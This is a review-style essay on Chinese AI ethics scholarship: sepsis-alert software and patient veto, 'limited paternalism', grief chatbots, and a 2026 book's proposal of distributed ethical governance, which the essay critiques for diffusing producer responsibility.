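Suppose a program flags possible sepsis in a clear-headed 70-year-old man two days after an operation. The doctor finds the alert credible and recommends antibiotics, but the man, who once reacted badly to a similar drug, refuses. The two remedies work well together here because the doctor has the authority to judge how likely sepsis is and how dangerous it would be to wait, while the man has the authority to decide what happens to his body. Lv and Du state explicitly that no treatment may go against the clear wishes of a patient competent to decide.

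If the doctor thinks the alert is false, but the man has seen it and demands antibiotics, the remedies do conflict, because the information that empowers him also gives him grounds to challenge the doctor. Lv and Du do not discuss such a case. Their position seems to favour the doctor, since a right to reject a machine's advice does not include a right to have it carried out. Patients would be better able to argue for a treatment, but they could not order it.

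If the man becomes confused, as people with sepsis often do, he cannot use his veto. Lv and Du mention a proposed tool that patients would train in advance by answering questions about imaginary medical situations, so that it could later be used to predict their preferences. They prefer this to software that makes such predictions from outside data. The tool's predictions could still be wrong, because people's preferences sometimes change once they are in hospital.

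Lv and Du call the arrangement they favour "limited paternalism". The name is slightly misleading, because if patients can always refuse, they are mostly receiving advice. The remaining paternalism is in which option the program presents as the default.

The argument also depends on how good the software is. The Epic figures are five years old. A much better program would resolve the complaint about missed cases but make the complaint about deference more serious, since doctors have more reason to defer to a program that is usually right. Lv and Du accept that doctors should consult a program that performs very well and, where appropriate, revise their own judgement. They also warn of the opposite error, that people may reject an algorithm instinctively, whether or not they know of any fault in it. They cite a 2022 article by Du on why some people dislike algorithms and others admire them.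 A hospital could find out which error its doctors make by recording how patients fare when doctors override the software.

### Ten days of talks

Lv and Du note that wearable sensors help people with diabetes manage their own health, but also make them responsible for readings that doctors and nurses used to handle. Du's earlier *Ethical Risks and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in "Resurrecting" the Deceased* (2024) considers programs that let people talk to a simulation of someone who has died. These programs may violate the dead person's privacy and dignity, interfere with grieving, and hurt the user repeatedly through technical faults. Du calls on users, as well as government, companies and technologists, to help prevent such harm.

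Du's book with Li and Liu, *AI伦理十日谈*, published by Shandong Science and Technology Press in June 2026, presents this idea to the general public. The three worked from an agreed outline with an editor from the press present, and finished before the Spring Festival. Each day's talk covered one topic. By Li's account, Du and Li both supported Liu's plan to start from daily life. In two essays about the book, Li names eight subjects: the limits of intelligence, medicine, privacy, driverless cars, robots that care for the elderly, robot partners, education and war.

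Li explains that the authors chose topics that concern everyone. People who never buy a driverless car may still meet one on the road. At the end of 2025, China had more than 323 million people aged 60 or over, 23% of the population. Li expects them and their families to press the makers of care robots for better designs.

The book's main proposal is distributed ethical governance, which divides ethical oversight of a technology among everyone involved with it, from designers to consumers and bystanders. Li makes the case for it in the book, although Du's 2024 article shares the basic idea. Li argues that ethical rules have often failed because the people who wrote them relied on policymakers, manufacturers and designers and forgot the public. Traffic lights, for example, work because countless people obey them. Ordinary users also know things that developers do not. Li compares these users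 to the blind men in the fable who each touch a different part of an elephant, because their partial reports add up to a better picture.

The traffic-light comparison is weaker than it looks, because any driver can see that a light is red, but a person talking to a chatbot usually cannot tell whether its makers designed it to manipulate lonely people. Yang and Du describe the same difficulty in their article, where they say consumers lack both the information and the money to check what firms tell them.

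Spreading duties to consumers also risks letting producers avoid responsibility. Du's 2017 paper warned of organised irresponsibility, and each added party gives the others someone else to blame. For example, a company that sells a glucose sensor could say that the patient should have noticed the faulty reading. Li concedes that governance aimed at designers and producers has clear targets when something goes wrong, but argues that it breaks down with complex products. That may be true, but adding millions of consumers does not make faults easier to trace.

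The proposal is more convincing as a way of finding problems early. Suppose a woman notices that her father's care robot ignores him when he speaks in dialect, a problem no laboratory test had revealed. It is reasonable to hope that she will report it, but if she does not, the manufacturer is just as much at fault for failing to test the robot on people who speak as he does. Li never denies that producers have duties, and hopes that public pressure will restrain leading firms' pursuit of profit. But neither essay specifies who would have to respond to the woman's report, or how soon, so the manufacturer could acknowledge it without fixing the problem.
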